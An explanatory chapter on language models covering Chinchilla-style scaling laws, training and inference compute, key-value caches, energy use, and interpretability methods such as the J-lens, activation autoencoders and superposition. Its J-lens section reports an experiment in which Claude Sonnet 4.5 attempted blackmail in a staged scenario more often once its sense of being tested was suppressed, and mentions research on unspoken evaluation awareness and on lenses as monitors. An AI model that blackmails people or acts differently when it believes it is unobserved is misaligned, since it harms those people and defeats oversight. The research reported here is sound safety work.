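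A developer with a fixed amount of compute, C, also has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra compute should go into size, with the number of parameters N growing as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens D as C^0.27. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found instead that size and data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, the older rule makes the model about 5.4 times larger and uses 1.9 times as much text, while the newer one multiplies both by about 3.2.

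They estimated the best split in three ways. They looked for the lowest loss that any of their training runs reached at each level of compute. They also fixed nine budgets, varied the model size within each, and located the bottom of the resulting valley. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because the next word of a text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. The best split of compute between parameters and data is the point where shifting a little from one to the other no longer lowers the loss, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. If α and β are equal, the best ratio of N to D is the same for every budget. Compute is proportional to N times D, so both must then grow as the square root of compute. The three methods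 estimated that N should grow as compute to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46.

The two rules give very different results at large compute budgets. DeepMind had trained its Gopher model with about 5.8 × 10²³ operations. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a smaller model, Chinchilla, on more text. The first row below uses formulas from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that reconstruct the advice of Kaplan and colleagues.

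| Use of about 5.8 × 10²³ operations | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' rule | 800 billion | 120 billion | 0.15 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues' rule | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 22 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It also needed about a quarter as much computation to run. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that this was their only comparison at large scale.

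They gave two reasons for the disagreement. First, developers usually shrink the step size of gradient descent during training, and Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model. A loss measured partway through was therefore higher than the model would have reached on a schedule that ended there, which made shorter training look worse than it was. Second, many of Kaplan and colleagues' models were very small, with under 100 million parameters.

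Later work has found further causes. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) used Hoffmann's formula to simulate training runs with the small models of the earlier study, leaving embeddings out of the parameter count. The simulated data gave an exponent close to Kaplan's 0.73. Embeddings can hold most of a small model's parameters. For example, a two-layer model of width 128 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has about 0.4 million parameters in its layers and 6.4 million in its embedding table.

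Hoffmann and colleagues also made mistakes. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI reconstructed the data behind the third method and found that the fitting software had stopped too early. The published margins of error were so narrow that achieving them would have required over 600,000 experiments. But the corrected fit agreed with the other two methods, which strengthens the main conclusion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis and also found that its advice still applied.

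*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) argues that Hoffmann's formula has no theoretical basis and fits the data poorly compared with standard machine-learning methods. It also finds that the loss curves bend on logarithmic axes, though some bending is expected because any irreducible loss E stops the curve from falling towards zero in a straight line. The advice to increase model size and data together therefore has good support, but the exact formula has less, so long extrapolations from it are risky. The popular rule of 20 tokens per parameter is even rougher. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a calibration based on actual training runs, since the fitted coefficients don't cleanly produce that number.

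Many developers now deliberately depart from the rule. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, and *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) puts its training text at about 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of about 77 billion parameters. According to the scaling laws, that larger model would predict better, but it would need nearly ten times as much compute to process each token.

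Hoffmann's rule finds the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) cites work by Sardana and colleagues that includes this compute and favours smaller models trained for longer if demand is high. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) also counts the benefit of sampling several answers to each question, which takes less compute with a small model. Better text also lowers the loss that a given amount of compute can reach, according to a DeepSeek finding cited in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026).

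### Training rewards only prediction

The loss doesn't depend on how readable a network is, so training doesn't favor either of the two "exclusive or" networks. Similarly, Kaplan and colleagues found that real language models with the same number of parameters had nearly the same loss whatever their shape. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. The deeper model can perform eight times as many successive steps, so the two may well work differently inside.

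The standard training loss has no term that rewards readable internals, though developers could add one. They therefore have little control over how readable a model is, and tools that find readable parts after training, such as sparse autoencoders, need additional compute.

### The arithmetic of training

Almost all the parameters of a transformer are entries in matrices. When the model processes a token, it multiplies each entry by one number and adds the product to a running total, which makes 2 operations per parameter. Backpropagation takes about twice as many. For each parameter, it needs one multiplication and one addition to calculate how the loss depends on that parameter, and another pair to pass the slope back to the layer before. In all, training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token:

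C ≈ 6ND

For Llama 3 8B, this gives 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations. A chip that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need 57 years, and a thousand such chips would need about three weeks. The larger translation model of 2017 needed 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/30,000 as many.

Training a recent frontier model takes around 10²⁶ operations, about 140 times the figure for Llama 3 8B, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide published by Epoch AI. Training the final version of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. That figure leaves out much of the computing used in development, because companies also run experiments and train models that they never release. At OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final run accounted for less than a quarter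 of research and development compute.

The formula 6ND does not depend on attention. An LSTM also uses each of its weights about once per token, so training one with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take a similar number of operations, although the operations would be much harder to spread over many chips.

### Attention over long texts

Attention requires computation that isn't reflected in the parameter count. With a causal mask, each head computes one score for the first token, two for the second, and so on, for a total of n(n + 1)/2 scores in a text of n tokens. The total is 15 for "The capital of France is", about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens, and about 2 million for 2,000. Doubling the length of a long text roughly quadruples the number of scores.

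This hardly mattered in 2017. Vaswani and colleagues noted that self-attention takes less computation than recurrence when the text has fewer tokens than the width of the model. Their base model had a width of 512, and nearly all sentences have fewer tokens than that.

The operation counts for Llama 3 8B show when attention begins to add significantly to the computation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a standard transformer without a mixture of experts. The 8B version has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and each head works with vectors of 128 entries. For every position it attends to, a head does about 256 operations to compute the score and another 256 to add the weighted value. Over all heads and layers, that is 512 × 32 × 32 = 524,288 operations per earlier position. Using the parameters requires 2 × 8 billion = 16 billion operations per token, regardless of the length of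 the text.

At the thousandth token, attention therefore adds about 3% to the computation the parameters require. The two amounts are equal at around 30,500 tokens. At 131,072 tokens, the longest text that the 3.1 version of this model accepts, attention takes about 69 billion operations for one new token, more than four times as many as the parameters require.

### The key-value cache

Long texts also take up memory. Because of the causal mask, the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them instead of recomputing them for every new token. This store is the key-value cache. In Llama-3.1-8B, groups of four heads share one set of keys and values, which leaves 8 sets per layer. Each number takes 2 bytes, so each token needs

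2 (key and value) × 32 layers × 8 sets × 128 entries × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB

The cache for a text of 131,072 tokens therefore takes 16 GiB, slightly more than the weights, which take about 15 GiB. Without sharing, it would take 64 GiB.

The cache also slows the model down. To write one token, the chip has to read all the weights and the whole cache from memory. At 3 trillion bytes per second, reading the weights takes about 5 milliseconds, whereas the chip from the earlier example could do the 16 billion operations in 0.04 milliseconds. Providers make up for this by processing many users' texts together, so the chip reads the weights once for all of them. But each conversation has its own cache, so ten conversations of the maximum length would need 160 GiB, and the chip would have to read all of it every time it added one token to each conversation.

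DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, not counting a separate lookup memory, but its cache is far smaller than Llama-3.1-8B's. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports 890 bytes per token, about 1/147 as much. At 131,072 tokens, the cache takes up 111 MiB instead of 16 GiB. This excludes the latest tokens, which each layer stores unmerged, but that part stops growing once the text is longer than the window. The cache is smaller because the model merges tokens, reuses the same keys and values across several layers, and stores numbers in 4 bits instead of 16. DeepSeek found that the 4-bit format made the model only marginally worse.

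### Energy and electricity

Published estimates for a simple chatbot query are mostly between 0.2 and 0.6 watt-hours (Wh). A 10-watt light bulb uses 0.5 Wh in three minutes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 Wh but gave no details of the calculation (quoted in Willison, 2025). Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* independently estimated 0.3 Wh. Ostrovsky's newer figure for a 100-word message to a free chatbot is 0.6 Wh, which includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

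*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh and the ordinary processors and memory beside them for 0.06 Wh. Machines on standby and overheads such as cooling each added about 0.02 Wh. A narrower method of counting gave 0.10 Wh, so estimates can differ by more than a factor of two just because of what they include.

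Median energy use per query is also a poor guide to total consumption, because a minority of queries use far more than the rest. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) modelled 50,000 queries and obtained a median of 0.297 Wh but a mean of 0.797 Wh. The most demanding 1% used over 8.6 Wh each. Multiplying the number of queries by the median would give only about 37% of the total.

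Long answers explain part of this spread. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) estimated in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* that an ordinary query to a large model uses a median of 0.31 Wh, and one that needs long reasoning uses 3.91 Wh. Mytton notes in *Energy use of AI inference* that these figures assume median answers of 300 and 5,000 tokens. Energy use rises roughly in line with the number of tokens.

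Agents, models that work through a task by themselves in many steps, use still more electricity. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, one heavy user counted 3.2 billion tokens from their own 1,138 prompts over eight weeks, or about 2.8 million tokens per prompt. Published methods put the electricity used at between 70 and 330 kWh, compared with about 0.3 kWh for the same prompts at the usual figure for a chatbot query. This is one person's record and may not be typical, but the gap is large enough to show that chatbot figures can't be used to estimate the electricity agents use.

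The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, up 17% from 2024. Consumption by AI-focused centres rose by 50%. The agency projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. Its *Energy demand from AI* had projected almost the same amount, 945 TWh, a year earlier. Ostrovsky estimates that AI computing was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, and writes that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year.

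The energy needed for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, according to the IEA. If simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh per year. Total consumption is still rising because more people use the models, and because reasoning, video and agentic tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query.

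Attention, the transformer's way of relating tokens, adds little to the cost of a short chat. At the thousandth token, it adds about 3% to the arithmetic. The rest of the cost depends on the model's size and how many tokens people ask it to process. When agents read hundreds of thousands of tokens, attention and the cache can account for most of the cost, and a different architecture can save a great deal.

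### Cheaper designs

A mixture of experts reduces the computation a large model needs, because each token uses only some of the parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Counting only the 49 billion active parameters, 6ND is about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If every token used all 1.6 trillion parameters, the total would be 3.2 × 10²⁶, more than Ostrovsky's figure for a frontier model.

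The saving doesn't extend to memory. At 4 bits each, 1.6 trillion parameters take up 800 GB, and the provider has to keep them all in memory because any token may need any expert. When the hardware processes tokens from many users at once, those tokens may together use nearly all the experts, in which case the chips still have to read most of the weights. The parameters a token doesn't use may also improve predictions less than the ones it does. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a study which found that the benefit of adding experts shrinks as models grow, though they suspect the study understated the benefit because it trained every model on the same amount of text.

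Sparse attention reduces the computation needed for long texts. DeepSeek estimates that, for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the computation needed to write one token rises by a quarter when the text grows from about 4,000 tokens to a million. (This estimate counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one.) For Llama-3.1-8B, which uses full attention, the same calculation gives about a 31-fold rise. But the scoring network that selects positions for each query must still examine many candidates, and if it doesn't select a sentence that matters, that layer can't attend to it. Merging tokens can also lose detail.

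Linear attention has a fixed-size memory, so neither the cache nor the computation per token grows with the text, but the model loses exact recall. The LSTMs that fell behind on later tokens also had a fixed-size memory, but their design is much older, so they are only indirect evidence about current linear attention. Kimi K3's developers evidently saw some risk, because they kept full attention in about a quarter of its layers, where the cache still grows with every token.

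## What can be read from the vectors passed between layers?

Each layer of a transformer passes the next one a vector for every token, and software can record all of these vectors. In Kimi K3, each has 7,168 entries. The individual entries of these residual stream vectors generally have no meaning of their own, so researchers look for meaningful directions in the vector space instead.

### No natural coordinates

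The neuron from the earlier example adds (1, 4) to a residual stream of (3, 1), making it (4, 5). If the output matrix's vector for "Paris" is (1, 0), the logit for "Paris" is 4.

Now rotate the stream, and all the vectors that read it or write to it, by about 53 degrees, which turns any (a, b) into (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b):

| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
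| Neuron's input weights | (1, −1) | (1.4, 0.2) |
| Neuron's activation | 2 | 2 |
| Neuron's output vector | (0.5, 2) | (−1.3, 1.6) |
| Stream afterwards | (4, 5) | (−1.6, 6.2) |
| Output vector for "Paris" | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Logit of "Paris" | 4 | 4 |

Every entry of the stream has changed, but the activation and the logit haven't, because a rotation preserves lengths and angles and therefore dot products. The same works in 7,168 dimensions if one rotates the embeddings and every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. So if the first entry of the original stream happened to measure "Frenchness", an equally good network would have it smeared over many entries. (Neurons are different. ReLU acts on each activation separately, so rotating a row of neuron activations before the ReLU would change the result.)

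In practice some directions do get special treatment. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries, which removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). RMSNorm skips this step, its division is unaffected by rotation, and one can multiply its learned scale into the next matrix before rotating.

The training algorithm matters too, because its steps can depend on the choice of coordinates. Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent, adapts the step size for each weight separately, and its first step moves every weight with a nonzero slope by about the same amount. With a step size of 0.01 and a slope of (1, 0), Adam moves one weight by 0.01. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same slope is (0.71, 0.71), so Adam moves both weights by 0.01 and the total step is 1.4 times as long. In 2023, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tentatively attributed the unusually large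 values in a few entries of real residual streams to Adam.

Nothing forces separately trained networks to use the same coordinates, so a fair comparison must allow for a rotation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that even language and vision models agree approximately after a rotation.

### Directions and probes

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents each feature as a direction, and the strength of the feature is how far the activation extends that way. An activation is then approximately a weighted sum:

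h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here each d is a fixed direction and each f is the strength of one feature. This format would be convenient because attention heads and MLPs read the stream through dot products and write to it by addition. Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026) adds that if many parts of a model produce the concept "basketball" and many others use it, it is efficient for them all to share one direction for it, much as programmers agree on an interface. Nanda thinks a concept that only one part produces and only one other part uses may not follow the shared format.

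Researchers test the hypothesis with linear probes. To find out whether a layer represents tense, they collect sentences labelled "past" or "present", record the layer's activation vectors, and fit a weighted sum of the entries that predicts the label. They then have to test the probe on new sentences, because a probe with 7,168 weights can usually fit 7,000 examples perfectly even if the labels are random.

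A probe that works on new sentences shows that the information is present and that a weighted sum can extract it, but not that the model uses it. Suppose a two-entry stream holds tense in its first entry and grammatical number in its second, and the only neuron that reads the stream has input weights (1, 0). A probe with weights (0, 1) would recover grammatical number perfectly, yet changing that entry would never affect the output. A probe can also detect something that merely accompanies the label, such as the word "yesterday" in past-tense sentences. To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activation along it and see what happens to the output.

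Another drawback of probes is that a researcher has to choose which property to look for. Lenses avoid this by turning an activation into a ranked list of words.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It applies the final normalisation and the output matrix directly to the vector from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. This works to some extent because each layer only adds to the stream, so a contribution that favours "Paris" can remain in the final vector. But the method relies on a direction meaning the same thing in every layer. This is often untrue in early layers, and the top-ranked words there tend to make no sense.

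The tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, corrects for the change between layers. It learns a matrix and a constant vector for each layer, trained so that the lens's output matches the model's final prediction. This makes it good at predicting the answer but less useful for finding the steps before it. For example, in the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the intermediate step is "spider" and the answer is "eight". If activations related to spiders usually precede the word "eight", training on the final output favors a lens that translates them as "eight" instead of "spider".

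### The J-lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, at Anthropic. A Jacobian is a table of slopes: it gives the change in each output entry for a tiny change in each input entry. They calculated how a nudge to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t changes the final vector at that position and each later one, t′, and averaged the results over positions and 1,000 prompts:

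J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

The lens multiplies an activation by this matrix and then does what the model does with its last vector:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where W_U is the output matrix. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, gives the logit lens.

An example with two-entry vectors shows how the two lenses differ. Suppose that, on average, nudging the first entry in a middle layer moves the final vector by (0, 2) per unit, and nudging the second moves it by (1, 0). The output vectors are (0, 1) for "Paris" and (1, 0) for "Lyon". For the middle-layer activation (1, 0), the logit lens scores "Paris" 0 and "Lyon" 1. The J-lens first turns the activation into (0, 2), so it scores "Paris" 2 and "Lyon" 0 (ignoring normalisation).

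Averaging over many prompts keeps an activation's general tendency to make the model more likely to output a word, and removes effects specific to any one sentence. Nanda attributes the advantage over the tuned lens to the size of the change made to the activation. A tiny change leaves the later neurons in nearly the same state, so it doesn't trigger the further reasoning that a fully active concept would.

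Including later positions matters because a model often retrieves facts before it needs them. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan", where it is an unlikely next word. Nanda points out that, in the paper's quantitative tests, versions of the J-lens limited to the next token were only slightly better than the logit lens. However, in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) mathematically break the lens's output down into predictions of a few concepts, and these predictions extend only a short way ahead.

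### What the J-space experiments found

The J-lens gives one direction per token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions, so one can write almost any activation as a mixture of these directions in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allowed only small mixtures, usually of at most 25 directions with positive weights. They call the set of such mixtures the J-space, and it accounted for at most 10% of the variation in activations at any layer.

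In Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main test model, the lens showed meaningful words from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, it showed "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped only the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 such two-step questions with randomly chosen replacements, the swap produced the answer that matched the replacement in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

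To test whether the "spider" direction simply contains some of the direction for "8", Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model computes "spider" first and then uses it.

They also built directions for the intermediate concepts without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. The J-space part of these directions typically accounted for 10–15% of their variance. Swapping only that part changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it on 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's J-space components fixed, the answer changed on 6%.

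Another experiment shows how information can be present but unused. Researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" showed up in the lens at similar rates in both tasks, so a probe for the language would probably have succeeded in both, even though the model relied on that direction only to name the author.

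Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position also affected some tasks much more than others. Removing them over the widest range of layers cut accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to almost zero, but left accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions essentially unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, a limited store whose contents many brain processes can use. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

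The evidence from sampled text is harder to interpret. In a staged scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could attempt blackmail, removing directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" raised the number of attempts from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. The rate at which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. Nanda suspects that part of the effect comes from suppressing the words themselves, since a model that has just written "this is a test" will probably continue differently from one that hasn't.

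### How far to trust the J-lens

The J-lens can name only concepts that have their own token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also ranks words without showing how they are connected, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could all appear without showing that the legs belong to the spider. At some positions the top words make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack words the model could say or hold them in a form the lens can't read. They don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model.

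Nanda, who reviewed the paper at Anthropic's invitation, found its core claims convincing. He repeated some of the experiments on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts to build the lens. The tests with several languages and misspelled words worked, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed, which he thinks may be due to a weaker model or his team's mistakes. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate result, so those results don't support the two-step explanation.

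The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens may also be modest. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for prompts where Minerva-7B represented something it did not output. The J-lens flagged 25 and the logit lens 21. For a question about the Mona Lisa, the J-lens showed the names of painters 16% of the way through the layers, where the logit lens showed nothing relevant. From 64% onwards, the two lenses gave almost identical results.

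Anyone who uses the J-lens as a detector also has to decide which words to look for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried several word lists, including one from Gurnee and colleagues, to test whether the J-lens could predict the behaviour of a model made for studying unspoken awareness of being tested.

For now, the J-lens is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the J-lens directions as useful for steering models too, but the Minerva study found the benefit mainly in reading activations. Nanda also expects errors in the directions to do more harm in interventions, because an intervention adds the whole direction, including the erroneous part.

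### Descriptions in ordinary language

Other methods describe activations in sentences. One inserts an activation into a prompt in place of a word and has the model describe it. Another trains a model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about activations. Training an oracle requires examples whose answers researchers already know, and the oracle can produce a plausible answer from the question alone, without using the activation.

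Natural language autoencoders avoid the need for known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to recover the activation. The training procedure rewards the verbalizer for text that makes the reconstruction accurate, and scores it by the fraction of variance explained:

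FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't require the text to be readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. The researchers therefore first trained both on ordinary summaries written by Claude, and added a penalty to keep the verbalizer's text readable. After training, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

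The descriptions have helped explain strange behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt's only obvious cue, the word "vodka". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

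They also tested whether the descriptions correspond to something the model uses. Partway through a rhyming couplet, the description of Opus 4.6's activation mentioned "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", edited related words to match, and had the reconstructor turn the original and edited descriptions into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes.

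The main weakness of these descriptions is that they can contain made-up details. For example, descriptions of a text on Korean history wrongly stated that it cited a particular chronicle. General themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared only once. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training went on. Comparing a description with the text also can't verify claims about the model's internal state, and a verbalizer that is itself a full language model may infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

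It also takes a lot of computation. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the main training stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a long document is impractical. By comparison, the J-lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer.

### Curved features

A single direction suits a feature that can be stronger or weaker, but not the days of the week. If Monday to Sunday were the points 1 to 7 on a line, two days after Saturday would be 8, and the model would need a special rule to get back to Monday. On a circle, each day forward is a turn of about 51 degrees, so two turns from Saturday reach Monday without a special rule.

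In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found such circles for days and months in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. When they moved the activation around the circle in the two larger models, the answers to questions such as "What is two days from Monday?" changed to match. The circle needs two dimensions, and it doesn't split into two independent features because both coordinates vary together from day to day.

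Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (October 2025) describes a curve with more bends. To predict the next line break in a text with limited line width, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this count as a position along a curve that winds through about six dimensions. Neighbouring counts stay close together, while the bends make distant counts easier to tell apart than they would be along a single direction. Some attention heads rotate this curve relative to a similar one for the line width, so that the two align when the line is almost full.

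The J-lens misses this count almost completely. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 continue passages with regular line breaks. The model broke its lines in about the right places, but the lens showed essentially no numbers. Replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties had no effect on the breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model used the count in both tasks, but only the question put it in a form that the lens can detect.

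Curved features contradict the strong form of the linear hypothesis, in which every feature is a single direction, but they are compatible with a weaker form, in which each feature occupies a few dimensions and an activation is still the sum of the features' contributions. Linear probes still partly work when the days of the week form a circle, because each of the circle's two coordinates is a weighted sum of the activation's entries. For example, a straight line can separate the weekend from the working days.

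Steering is more likely to go wrong. With Monday at (1, 0), Thursday is at about (−0.90, 0.43), and the midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre of the circle. A researcher who pushes an activation from Monday towards Thursday along this line would weaken the model's representation of the day instead of passing through Tuesday and Wednesday. Staying on the circle requires knowing that it is there, and neither a single probe direction nor a ranked list of words would reveal its shape.

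## How can a network represent more concepts than it has neurons?

A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly, as long as few are active at once. If an activation is a sum of feature directions, each feature is easiest to read when its direction is at right angles to all the others. But a space with 7,168 dimensions has room for only 7,168 such directions, and a language model probably needs to represent far more people, places, phrases and grammatical patterns than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent the extra features using overlapping directions, which causes some interference between features.

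### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a model has to represent three features of a text, "French", "cooking" and "computer code", with two numbers. Their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. To read a feature, the model takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and applies a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero.

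| Active features | Activation | Readouts (French, cooking, code) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and cooking | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the readout is exact. When two are active, as in a French recipe, both come out at half their true strength. A more elaborate decoder could still recover them, because no other pair of features produces that activation. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no decoder can recover the features when all three are active, because the activation is then the same as when none is.

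Whether this arrangement is worth using depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each is active with probability p, independently of the others. The arrangement's average squared error is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and always guess the average for the third, which gives an error of p(1 − p). At p = 0.01, the overlapping arrangement has an error of 0.00015, compared with 0.0099 for the alternative. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3, and above that, dropping a feature gives a lower error.

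The ReLU is essential here because without it, a single active feature would produce two false readings of −0.5. Even with the best constants added to the readouts, the error would always be 1.5 times the error from dropping one feature.

### Room in high dimensions

Random directions tend to be closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions. Suppose two random vectors in d dimensions each have length 1. We can choose the coordinates so that the first vector lies along the first axis, which makes their dot product the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, so each is 1/d on average, and the dot product is typically about 1/√d. At Kimi K3's width of 7,168, this is 0.012, or an angle of about 89.3 degrees.

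The chance that two random directions have a dot product outside the range −ε to ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2), so one can draw about e^(dε²/4) random directions before expecting one pair to fall outside it. With ε = 0.1 and a width d of 7,168, that is about 60 million directions. Doubling the width squares this number, to about 4 quadrillion.

These figures describe only pairs of features, and interference adds up when many features are active. If k other features are fully active in random directions, the error in a readout is typically √(k/d), where d is the width. With 100 active features at width 7,168, the error is about 0.12. That is small for any one readout, but among a million inactive features, about a dozen would appear more than half active by chance. With 2,000 active features, the typical error is 0.53, and the readouts are nearly useless.

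So a model can store far more features than it can use at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) expresses this as an ordering in which active features are far fewer than neurons, and neurons are far fewer than features. Recovering the active features from an activation is closely related to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero. If a decoder searches for the smallest set of features that could have produced the activation, the number of neurons needed is roughly proportional to the number of active features. Shi and colleagues report that it grows nearly as the square of the number of active features if a single fixed linear readout has to work for every combination of them.

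### Toy Models of Superposition

Room for overlapping directions doesn't mean that training will use it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this with networks small enough to check completely. The input x is a list of n artificial features, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses them into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct them:

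h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and the network uses the same directions for writing and reading. Training minimises the squared errors, each multiplied by an importance Iᵢ:

L = sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features and inputs

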